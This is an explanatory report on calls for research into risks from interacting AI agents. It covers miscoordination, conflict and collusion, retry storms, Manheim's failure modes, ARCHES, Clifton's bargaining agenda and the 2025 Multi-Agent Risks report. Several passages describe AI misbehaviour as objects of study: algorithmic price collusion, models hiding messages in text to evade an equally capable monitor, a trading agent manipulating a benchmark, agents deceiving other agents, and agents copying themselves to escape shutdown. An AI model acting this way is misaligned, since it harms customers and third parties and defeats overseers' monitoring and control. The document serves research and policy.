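# Calls for research into the risks of interacting AI agents: what has been proposed and what remains unstudied

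## What multi-agent risks are, and why tests of single models miss them

A multi-agent risk is a risk of harm that arises from how AI agents interact and that may be absent when each agent runs alone. Most work in AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, examines one model at a time. Researchers check whether the model follows its instructions, whether it can do dangerous things, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. Since 2018, some researchers, funders and government bodies have argued that even good answers to these questions would leave some risks unexamined, because AI systems increasingly interact with one another.

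### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools and reacts to the results over many steps. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step and the software around it carries the step out, for example by editing a file or running a search. The software then returns the result to the model, which plans the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense, because it has no loop.

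An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Someone who sends an agent to book a flight is its principal for that task.

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. Two agents that write to the same folder form a system even if they never exchange messages, because what one leaves there can change what the other does next. Ten running copies of the same agent count as ten agents, because each has its own task and history.

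The risks depend a lot on how many principals the agents act for. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a case with only one, in which agents built on Claude, the company's own model, share the daily upkeep of a codebase. Each agent has a task, such as sorting feedback or reviewing changes, while people set the goals and review the output. A single organisation chooses every agent's instructions, can read all the records, and can shut the whole system down.

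A multi-principal system is a multi-agent system whose agents act for different principals. One example is Moltbook, a forum opened in January 2026 where AI agents post and comment while humans watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented there by early October. The security firm Wiz traced the forum's 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people. Each agent follows its owner's instructions but also reads what other people's agents write, and no owner can see those agents' instructions.

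Some cases fall in between. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each sent an agent to trade a book for one they would rather read. The agents had different principals and haggled with one another. But a single company ran the market, so its researchers could replay every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, which nobody can do with Moltbook.

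Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few connect agents on purpose, except in programming. But agents used by different employees of the same company do interact through shared documents and calendars. A firm can also acquire a multi-principal system without deciding to, for example when a customer sends an agent to deal with the firm's customer-service agent. The firm neither chose nor controls the customer's agent. This is why the Australian report sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents, from one organisation's authority, through rules that several organisations share, to no common authority.

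### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. It separately lists seven risk factors, which are conditions such as private information or fast feedback that can lead to any of the three types.

Miscoordination occurs when agents that want compatible outcomes fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of an older model, GPT-3.5. They trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if all drivers follow it, but the trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

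Conflict occurs when agents with opposed goals act in ways that leave them or others worse off than an available agreement would. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if every diner has one, nobody can find a table even though half the seats are empty. All the diners would be better off if each were limited to one booking.

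Collusion means that agents cooperate against the interests of their principals or of third parties. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, margins then rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. The algorithms were far simpler than a modern agent, and the collusion is inferred from prices. The case is still worrying, because drivers paid more and software can learn that high prices are profitable without being instructed to collude.

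### Ten agents and one service

Suppose a shared service, such as a database, can handle 100 requests a minute, and an agent normally sends it 8. When replies are late, the agent resends unanswered requests, up to a total of 15 requests a minute. This design is sensible because networks do lose messages, and the limit keeps the agent from flooding the service.

A thorough tester runs the agent alone and freezes the service for a minute. The agent goes up to 15 requests, which pile up until the service resumes and clears them in about ten seconds. The agent then drops back to 8 and passes the test.

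Ten such agents in ordinary work send 80 requests a minute to a service that can handle 100. If the service freezes for a minute, all ten agents meet the delay and each goes up to 15 requests a minute, for a total of 150. When the service resumes, its queue grows by 50 requests every minute, which lengthens the delay and keeps the agents repeating their requests. Only 80 of the 150 requests arriving each minute are new. If the service takes requests in order and can't tell a repeat from a new one, about 47 of every 100 it handles are repeats. It then finishes only about 53 new jobs a minute, down from 80, and nothing in the agents' design will restore the earlier rate.

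With six agents or fewer, the service can handle the load even if every agent sends its maximum (6 × 15 = 90). With thirteen or more, the load exceeds capacity even when every agent sends only its normal amount (13 × 8 = 104). With seven to twelve, the service can be either healthy or jammed, and a brief disturbance is enough to jam a healthy one. Even a test of all ten agents together would therefore find no problem if nothing went wrong that day. One careful owner can't clear the jam, because the total is still 143 if a single agent falls back to 8. Eight of the ten have to fall back together before the load drops below capacity (8 × 8 + 2 × 15 = 94), and they have to stay there while answers are still coming late, contrary to their design. This is miscoordination, because every owner wants a working service and nobody gains from the jam.

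Even a better test of the single agent would have missed the fault, because whether a ceiling of 15 is safe depends on how many other agents there are. Engineers call the result a retry storm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a cap on each attempt doesn't prevent a retry storm when many attempts fail together, and recommends limiting the share of total traffic that retries may take up. Someone has to see the total traffic to apply that limit. A company can do so for its own team, but ten owners who don't know about each other can't. Whoever operates the service might impose a limit on them all.

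*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. On 15 April 2026, the researchers started 11 programming agents at once on a single Anthropic account. Three failed because of connection and server errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure use. The service had enough capacity to run all 11 one after another, and the researchers estimate that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. They then simulated a service that accepted 50 requests a minute. All the mock agents finished their work in a run of five, but none did in runs of 10, 20 and 50. The difference is so sharp partly because a mock agent stops permanently at its first unrecoverable error.

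In that simulation, automatic retries with growing and partly random waits did more than any other single measure to keep agents running. But retries cause trouble when they all happen at the same time. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 requests switching at once to a backup provider that might allow only 15 a minute. The rejected requests all wait exactly two seconds, then retry together and hit the limit again, so it never resets. Randomly varying the waiting times breaks the cycle.

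Agents that choose for themselves can also end up making the same choice at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 language-model agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. One server could take six jobs a round and the other two. The agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups in this condition, all 16 agents first chose the larger server, the ten it turned away moved together to the idle smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. These groups needed four rounds to finish the work, while a good split would have taken two. When the researchers hid the request counts, the jobs finished sooner. It is hard to fault any one agent for trying the idle server, but ten tried it at once and it could take only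 two.

### What a test of the parts leaves out

The service jams because there are many agents, but two can be enough to cause harm when their permissions combine. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send mail outside but cannot read the records. Each passes a test for leaks on its own, because a leak needs both abilities. But if the first can pass text to the second, together they can leak the records. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that when a forbidden result depends on several abilities jointly, agents that cannot reach it separately may reach it together. Checking components one by one therefore gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. The proof uses a deliberately minimal counterexample and does not predict that real systems will fail this way. Experiments are needed to find out how often they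 contain such a combination.

Another reason single-agent tests miss conflict is that there may be nothing wrong with the agent. The restaurant assistant does exactly what its user wants. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning every agent with its own principal will not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. On this view, even a complete solution to aligning each agent with its principal, the focus of most AI safety work, would leave part of the danger in place.

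Single-agent tests are still useful, because many group failures begin with one agent's error, which other agents accept and pass on. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain of three agents, a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor that the chain would fail. Improving individual agents therefore leaves fewer errors to spread. For the failures that remain, they recommend testing the assembled system in the configuration that will be used, over many rounds, since group failures often take time to build up. A company can do this with its own team of agents. When the agents belong to different owners, no one controls them all, so testers have to use a simulated population, which may not resemble the real one.

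### The calls for research

In this report, a call for research can be any of four kinds of document. A research agenda sets out open questions and argues that researchers should study them. A position paper argues for a view of the problem and may leave the detailed questions to others. A funding call offers money for work on the questions it lists. A government report reviews risks for officials and identifies what officials do not yet know. This last category also includes reports by international expert panels.

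Computer scientists studied multi-agent systems long before anyone built agents on language models. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a funding call from a philanthropic organisation, names forerunners as far back as 1986. The documents examined here start later, when the worry about advanced AI and the worry about interaction began to meet:

- **2018:** David Manheim's paper on failures among several interacting AI systems, which Hammond and colleagues date to 2019.
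- **2020:** three agendas, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, by Jesse Clifton, and by Allan Dafoe and colleagues.
- **February 2025:** *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues.
- **2025:** an agenda on security between agents, and Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*.
- **2026:** the second International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment with the backing of more than 30 countries.
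- **June 2026:** the funding call from Schmidt Sciences, worth up to $10 million and from here on "the joint call".
- **August 2026:** the Australian report by Reid and colleagues.

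## The first agendas, 2018 to 2020

When the first calls for this research appeared, hardly anyone was running agents on language models. The deployed programs that already interacted with one another were mostly trading algorithms and online shops' pricing bots. The early agendas drew on these examples, on game theory, and on the ways people and governments fail to get along.

### Manheim's five failure modes

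A designer often can't measure what they want, so they give a system a metric that usually correlates with it. If the system optimizes the metric strongly enough, the metric stops correlating with what the designer wants. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. One program meant to sort lists returned an empty list, because an empty list counts as sorted.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, asked how this problem changes when several systems optimise at once. In his account, a multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that can do well in some settings hurts its own results because of what other agents do. This can happen even if nobody intends harm and the wider system keeps working.

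Manheim thinks such failures are very hard to avoid, because an agent that plans around others needs a model of them, and every model leaves something out. He uses poker to show how fast the difficulty grows. By his count, the cards alone allow 2.8 × 10¹² combinations for two players of Texas Hold'em, 3.3 × 10¹⁵ for three and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ for four. Betting makes this harder. A bet reveals something about the bettor's hand, but a good player bets partly to mislead, so each player has to model the others' reasoning as well as the cards.

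Manheim sorts the failures into five modes. In *accidental steering*, several agents together change a system in a way that none of them could have alone. One of his examples is overfishing. Suppose ten fleets fish ten bays, and the whole stock collapses if the total catch passes 100 tonnes. If each fleet catches 9 tonnes, the total is 90 and the stock survives. If each raises its catch to 11 tonnes, the total is 110 and the stock collapses. In Manheim's notation, each agent i raises its own metric xᵢ. The value of their shared goal is a + Σxᵢ when the sum is at or below a threshold T, and a − Σxᵢ when it is above T.

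Two pricing bots on Amazon once drove the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. Each bot followed a simple rule. Suppose, for example, that one bot always charges 25 per cent more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1 per cent less than the first. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they raise the price by about 24 per cent a round, so a $50 book passes $23 million after 62 rounds.

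*Coordination failure* is another name for miscoordination. In Manheim's model, each agent gets a share of a resource proportional to its bid, and the money it bids is no longer available for using that share. If two laboratories with 10 units of money each both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left for research. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Manheim compares this to scientists who spend their time writing grant applications, and notes that the waste can occur even when all the agents want exactly the same thing.

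The remaining modes involve a victim and an opponent. In *adversarial optimisation*, the opponent learns how the victim decides and steers it into situations that it handles badly. A trader can quickly buy a lot of an asset, wait for other traders' algorithms to treat this as a rising market, and sell to them at the higher price. In *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent tampers with the victim's evidence. It may post orders that it means to cancel, write fake reviews, or hide real trades in private exchanges. In *goal co-option*, the opponent gets control of the computer or data that the victim relies on and rewrites the victim's reward, output or training labels. Manheim cites an attack on a common type of classifier in which changing a limited number of labels severely damaged its performance.

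He then reviewed the remedies that safety researchers had proposed for single systems and found that few would work for interacting agents. An agent that settles for a good-enough result is less likely to exploit others or to overshoot by accident, but others can still exploit it. Human supervision was already too slow for many systems. Formal safety guarantees looked workable for self-driving cars because the physics of collisions is well understood, but few other domains are understood that well. Once unsafe agents were in wide use, he thought little short of recalling them would help.

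Manheim conceded that the failures so far had done little damage, but he expected them to get worse as agents became more capable. His argument doesn't quite establish this, because he also holds that simple agents fall victim to agents with better models of them. If so, greater capability should help victims protect themselves as well as help opponents exploit them, and toy models can't show which effect is larger. Manheim also acknowledges a gap in his list. Nearly all the examples involve two parties or several agents acting separately, so the list leaves out groups that coordinate to manipulate a system, a category that would include collusion.

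### ARCHES: one or many on each side

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction. They did not argue that extinction is likely, and they wrote mainly for researchers who already had some interest in the danger. Their central concept is *prepotent* AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop even if everyone agreed to try. People need a narrow range of air, temperature and food, so Critch and Krueger expect that a change of this size would probably kill us unless someone took great care to prevent that. A single system could be prepotent, and so could many systems collectively.

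"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) describes the use of AI as delegation and distinguishes four cases by how many people delegate and how many systems they delegate to.

| Who delegates | To how many systems | Example | Directions in ARCHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person or institution | One | A manager with a scheduling assistant | 12 |
| One person or institution | Several | A company with a fleet of delivery robots | 8 |
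| Several | One | A committee of states overseeing one powerful system | 5 |
| Several | Several | Passengers whose self-driving cars share a road | 4 |

An institution counts as one if it is unified enough for an AI system to treat it as a single person. They leave open when an institution meets this condition. In this reference, "multi-principal system" means the many-to-many case in the bottom row.

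Critch and Krueger thought this case was neglected because most technical safety research had dealt with one person and one system. They understood this focus, since a single person and system are easier to think about, and getting a system to do what even one person wants is hard enough. They also found that two earlier agendas, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), did not deal directly with systems that serve several stakeholders.

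Critch and Krueger argued that the simple case of one system serving one person would not last, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. If a company builds the first powerful system that reliably does what one person wants, governments and other outsiders will want a share of the control, and the founders may disagree about what to do with it. More than one person or group will then direct the system. There will also be more systems, because the company can make money by selling copies and rival laboratories will try to reproduce the achievement.

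Critch and Krueger acknowledge that people may manage to coordinate by ordinary political means, without technical work in advance. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries agreed on in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Their counterexample is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden fall in the stock market that they trace to competing firms' trading algorithms. They don't predict which precedent is the better guide, but conclude that it would be wise to think through the many-to-many case in technical detail before the world needs the answers. That's hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much effort this case deserves compared with the others. Only 4 of the 29 research directions they list are for the many-to-many case, though they expected progress on the simpler cases to help with it.

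In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger raise the problem of how to shut down a group of agents, but they offer no research plan and leave readers to find concrete next steps. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one agent can be dangerous when all the agents follow it together. A hospital can manage when one doctor stays home sick, but not when every doctor does. Shutting down only some of the agents can be even worse. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not if the air traffic controllers have all stopped work, so a shutdown that removes the controllers should also ground the pilots. It also isn't clear what shutting down an agent means if it can first copy its code to another system.

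The many-to-many case includes the question of when outsiders should be allowed to inspect a laboratory's work. Critch and Krueger wanted criteria for how much computing power or data a group would need to build a prepotent system, so that inspections could start below that level. But they noted that laboratories might buy slightly less hardware than would trigger an inspection, much as drivers tend to travel at or very near the speed limit.

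Critch and Krueger also asked whether people would keep a place in an economy of machines. If autonomous companies come to run mines, factories and supply chains, trade mostly with one another, and can keep growing without human workers or customers, people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed, even though nobody decided to build such an economy. Critch and Krueger therefore proposed a search for "human-compatible equilibria", roles in which nobody has much to gain from replacing a person with a machine. One obstacle is trust between people and machines. Critch had shown in 2019 that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate where self-interested players would normally betray each other. People can't publish their source code, so the machines might do business with one another and leave people out. ARCHES therefore warns repeatedly about research that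 helps machines coordinate only with machines.

### Clifton: why rational agents fight

Clifton's 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applied a puzzle from the study of war to AI. Fighting is destructive, so it is unclear why rational parties ever fight instead of agreeing to the division they expect a fight to produce and avoiding the losses. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, feared that such systems would waste enormous value through destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, where each party has reason not to cooperate even though everyone would be better off cooperating.

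Clifton's example is a territorial dispute, illustrated here with hypothetical numbers. Countries A and B both want a territory worth 100 to each. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, in which each side would suffer losses worth 5. By fighting, A can expect 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65, and B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25. Any division that gives A between 65 and 75 is at least as good as war for both. If the territory can't be divided, the countries could avoid deaths by letting a war simulator they both trust pick the winner at the same odds. A would then expect 70 and B 30.

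Clifton drew on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why this fails, and considered private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments the most plausible.

The first problem is private information. Suppose B is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only B knows which. A wins 70 per cent of wars against a weak B and 30 per cent against a strong one. A weak B will settle for 25, but a strong B wants at least 65. B can't prove it is strong by saying so, because a weak B would say the same to get the better offer. If A can make only one final offer, it can guarantee peace by offering 65 and keeping 35. If it offers 25 instead, a weak B accepts, which leaves A with 75, and a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 25. The average is 50, so A makes the low offer and goes to war half the time.

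A better bargaining procedure couldn't guarantee peace either. To do so, it would have to give B at least 65 whether B is weak or strong, since otherwise a weak B would pose as strong. But A can expect 45 from fighting without knowing B's strength, so it won't accept less. That adds up to 110, but there is only 100 to divide. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, likewise conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power.

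Two countries can go to war because they can't commit to a deal, even when neither has any secrets and the territory is easy to divide. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning will drop from 70 to 30 per cent next year. B would promise A 65 per cent of the territory permanently to avoid a war today. But A knows that next year B could threaten to fight and push A's share down to 25 per cent. If A cares about who holds the land in the long run, it does better to fight now. Both countries would prefer an enforceable deal, but nobody can enforce B's promise.

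Commitment can cause bargaining failures as well as prevent them. Suppose two agents each demand a share of 100 units. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. If one agent visibly binds itself to demanding 60, the other's best reply is to demand 40, so commitment benefits an agent as long as the other hasn't also committed. But if both commit to 60 before either sees the other's commitment, the demands add up to 120 and both get nothing, even though they could have had 50 each and either would have preferred 40 to nothing.

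This can happen even if neither agent is foolish. Suppose an agent that waits gets 50 if the other also waits, and 40 if the other has committed to 60. If the other commits with probability q, committing brings 60(1 − q) on average, and waiting brings 40q + 50(1 − q). Committing is better whenever q is below 20 per cent, so two agents that each expect the other to wait will both commit. If each commits exactly 20 per cent of the time, neither can gain by committing more or less often. They then collide in 4 per cent of cases, and each gets 48 on average. That risk may be tolerable when the loss is 100 units of money, but Clifton had in mind collisions between very powerful systems, some of which might have committed to carrying out threats.

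Because the earlier commitment wins, each side is tempted to commit before it has learned much about the other. Clifton wanted to know whether transparency would slow down or speed up this *commitment race*. It might slow the race down, because a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. It might also speed the race up, because commitments work better when the other side can see them. There is little point in throwing your steering wheel out of the window during a game of chicken if the other driver can't see you do it. AI systems, unlike people, may be able to show each other their code. Two programs dividing 100 could each demand 60 by default but only 50 on finding that the other is an exact copy. Copies would then split evenly, but two such programs from different designers, with slightly different code, would still both demand 60 and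 fail to agree.

The agenda also calls for work on *surrogate goals*, a little-known proposal for making threats less harmful. The designer gives an agent an extra, harmless goal that its principal doesn't care about, in the hope that a blackmailer will threaten that goal instead of something the principal values. This can only work if the blackmailer finds the surrogate goal as good a target as what the principal values.

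Clifton acknowledged that real AI systems may not behave like the rational agents of game theory, especially if people are involved in their decisions, and that some critics think naive use of such models did harm during the Cold War. Clifton also noted that research into credible commitment could end up helping those who make threats.

### Cooperative skills and their misuse

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) took a more hopeful approach. They thought that AI researchers had spent too much effort on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. An agent can learn nothing about cooperation from these games, and most games are different. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, and in the great majority the players have some common interest.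 Yet about 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent research in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. The difference is large, although the figures are rough because the papers were sorted by keyword.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of coordination. Alignment research addresses the "vertical" problem of getting a system to do what its principal wants. Cooperative AI mainly addresses the "horizontal" problem of coordinating several principals whose wishes all count, and it takes those wishes as given. They divided the work into four areas: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrated each with a small game and with self-driving cars.

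**Understanding** means predicting what others will do, or grasping the beliefs and preferences behind it. In the paper's example, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problems C and D. Column strictly prefers C, while Row doesn't mind which problem they choose as long as they work together. If Row knew this, both would choose C and score 1 each. Otherwise, Row should choose C only if Column is more than about 52 per cent likely to choose it. Without knowing Column's preferences, Row may well choose D, which leaves Row with 0 and Column with 0.5. On the road, a self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. The main difficulty is learning the preferences of someone who may gain by misrepresenting them. Greater understanding also doesn't always help. Two players who know exactly when their repeated game will end can reason backwards from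 the last round and betray each other from the start.

**Communication** matters when knowing the payoffs isn't enough for agents to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after the stag together score 1 each, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Hunting the stag makes sense only if the other hunter is at least 55 per cent likely to come. Saying "stag" solves the problem, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by following through. Machines can do this only if they have a shared language and a fast enough connection. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether cars of different brands could communicate well enough to drive safely in close convoy. Talk helps much less when interests conflict. In a game of chicken, a driver who announces that he won't swerve may be bluffing.

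Commitment can help where talk fails. If one driver cannot swerve, the other will, and they avoid a crash. In ordinary traffic, a driver may let another car into the lane only if it will keep moving across rather than stay there. Agents might make such promises credible through reputation, contracts, special hardware, or delegation to someone else who will carry them out. But, as in the demand game, the result is a disaster if both drivers commit to going straight at the same moment. The paper's distinction between conditional and unconditional commitments is therefore important, because "I will drive straight whatever happens" creates the risk of this collision while "I will cooperate if and only if you do" does not.

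**Institutions** are the rules and customs that change the game itself. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with the paper's payoffs, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 1.5. Betrayal is always the better choice. If the players may meet again after each round, and a betrayed player never cooperates again, betrayal gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation is then the better choice when the probability of another round exceeds one third. A rule that brings the same parties back together can produce cooperation without changing anyone's character. For traffic, Dafoe and colleagues suggest congestion charges and navigation apps that direct drivers to routes that are better for everyone. They wanted this work to start early, because conventions and protocols are hard to change once everyone depends on them.

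Dafoe and colleagues said that all four abilities can also do harm. Companies that understand one another's costs, communicate easily, keep their promises and punish cheats can more easily keep prices high at their customers' expense. For the companies, this is successful cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues define their subject as helping agents improve their joint welfare, and whether price fixing does that depends on whether the customers' welfare is included.

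Coercion is even more closely related to cooperation. A threat is a conditional commitment, just like a promise, and the same understanding of others that lets an agent find a fair deal also lets a blackmailer work out what the victim is afraid of losing. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" acknowledges that it can be hard to teach an agent cooperation without also teaching it coercion and competition, and it makes the study of such downsides part of the field. Institutions seem the most promising place to separate cooperation from coercion, because rules can treat promises and threats differently. Courts enforce contracts, but Clifton points out that the law usually won't let someone arrange to go to prison if they fail to carry out a threat. It is much less clear who would enforce such a rule among agents with different owners.

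### What the authors feared most

Manheim was most concerned about systems already in use. He accepted that a single superintelligent system was a greater threat to human survival, but thought that failures between agents needed immediate attention. Critch and Krueger worried about extinction, including gradual extinction for which no single developer would be responsible. Clifton's employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, worried about suffering on a vast scale. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* lists cases in which agents deliberately cause great suffering among the largest such risks the Center expects. Dafoe and colleagues wrote more about what the world loses when people fail to cooperate, and their main example was COVID-19, which killed millions.

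The sharpest disagreement is over whether to make AI systems better at cooperating. The Center considered this valuable for anyone who cares about the long-run future, whether or not they share its focus on suffering, and Dafoe and colleagues proposed to build a field around it. Critch and Krueger saw more danger in it. In their machine economy, the systems cooperate very well, and people lose out as a result. The two positions are compatible if researchers can build cooperative skills that include people and don't work equally well among machines alone, but nobody had shown how to do that by 2020.

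Clifton was also unsure whether a world with one dominant AI system would be safer than a world with many, as were Critch and Krueger. Clifton thought that one dominant system seemed likely to mean less conflict, but doubted it was that simple, because scholars of international relations disagree about whether one dominant state has that effect. Critch and Krueger thought the answer depended on whether research showed that the relationships between very powerful systems could be managed. Such systems might then keep one another in check, but if their relationships proved too complex to make safe, Critch and Krueger thought humanity should build at most one, and perhaps none.

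Of the four documents, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had the clearest influence on institutions. It was prepared for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2020. According to a summary of the paper by GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked, it inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which now funds research in this area. The foundation's first technical report was the 2025 study by Hammond and colleagues, who include Clifton and three of Dafoe's co-authors, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson. Schmidt Sciences lists all four documents among the work behind the joint call of 2026, which again includes the question of how agents can make credible commitments when nobody is there to enforce them.

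## The 2025 report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI"

The agendas of 2018 to 2020 dealt with advanced agents that nobody could test yet. By February 2025, when the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers could put language models in a group and watch what went wrong. The report has 44 authors from universities, safety organisations and companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, though not all of them endorse every claim. Hammond and colleagues wanted to explain how particular harms come about, whereas earlier authors had mostly listed research problems or the abilities agents would need. They excluded any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

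"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" illustrates the risks with 13 case studies. Three are historical events and seven are other researchers' results. The remaining three are small experiments run for the report where neither was found.

### How the failure types follow from goals

The type of failure depends on whether people want the agents to cooperate and on how far the agents' goals agree. If people want cooperation and the agents have identical goals, any failure is miscoordination. Goals are identical only if the agents win or lose together, so two agents that each want the same prize for themselves have different goals. If the goals overlap only in part, a failure to cooperate is conflict. If the goals are completely opposed, no failure of cooperation is possible, because one agent can gain only what another loses. In a market, by contrast, people want the agents to compete, and the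 failure is collusion.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict more broadly than people do in everyday speech. An outcome counts as conflict if some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. If two agents can share 100 units and end up with 40 each, that is conflict, because they could have had 50 each. A split of 90 and 10 is not conflict, even if it is unfair, because the poorer agent can gain only at the other's expense.

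The report's driving experiment with the ambulance tested miscoordination. GPT-4 Vision described a simulated road scene, and each of the two trained models chose a move based on the description. The result shows that training each agent to drive well in its own country can make them coordinate badly with each other. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers deliberately taught the models incompatible rules.

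On conflict, "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" cites a test in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs, although a collapse hurts every agent.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion, however, could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with what people want. In one study they cite, models had to hide messages in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 26 per cent.

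### Seven conditions that lead to failure

The seven risk factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't consider the list complete.

An *information asymmetry* exists when one agent knows something important that another doesn't. The classic example is a used-car market. Suppose half the cars are good, worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to the owner, and half are bad, worth 4 to a buyer and 2 to the owner. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay 7 at most, so the owners of good cars keep them, even though a sale at 9 would benefit both sides. More intelligence doesn't solve this, because the owner of a bad car still has a reason to call it good. Agents may also learn to create false impressions. In one study, a trading program that learned only to maximise profit began to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled the other traders. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to find ways for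 agents to prove private facts to one another, for example with cryptography. They also note that most work on AI deception concerns the deception of people, and that few have studied how agents deceive other agents.

*Network effects* depend on who is connected to whom. For their second experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, a new copy of GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions using the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6 per cent of the remaining facts in each rewrite would produce this drop, and an editor who checked only one rewrite might well accept a loss that small.

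However, this experiment doesn't really need a network, because a single model that rewrote its own drafts eight times would presumably lose facts in the same way. The report's own rule would then exclude the risk. One danger that does need many agents is that most of them may run on a few underlying models, so that one flaw would make them all fail together. The research proposals include monitoring whole networks, releasing model updates gradually, and testing whether cheap small models can stand in for expensive ones in simulations.

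Agents also change over time, because training rewards some behaviour and users keep the agents that serve them well. These *selection pressures* can favour undesirable traits. If an action lowers an agent's score by 1 and its rival's by 3, an agent rewarded for its own score will avoid it, but an agent rewarded for its lead over the rival gains 2. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, copies of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini played a repeated social dilemma in which later generations could inherit successful strategies. The Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The GPT-4 groups started at around 70 per cent and declined, and the Gemini groups often fell below 60 per cent. Hammond and colleagues ask whether rewards for beating others make language-model agents more prone to conflict, and whether the effect survives later training on other tasks.

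*Destabilising dynamics* arise when agents keep adapting to one another. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions by trial and error, reliably finds the best strategy for a single learner under modest conditions. When several learners have partly different goals, the same method can make them cycle through strategies without ever settling. The report's main example is the flash crash of 2010, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the day before. Later studies concluded that fast trading algorithms made the crash worse but didn't cause it, a more cautious account than the one in ARCHES. Hammond and colleagues knew of no true chaos among the most advanced AI systems. They want researchers to find out when it would occur, and regulators to consider automatic pauses, staggered model updates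 and limits on how many agents may interact.

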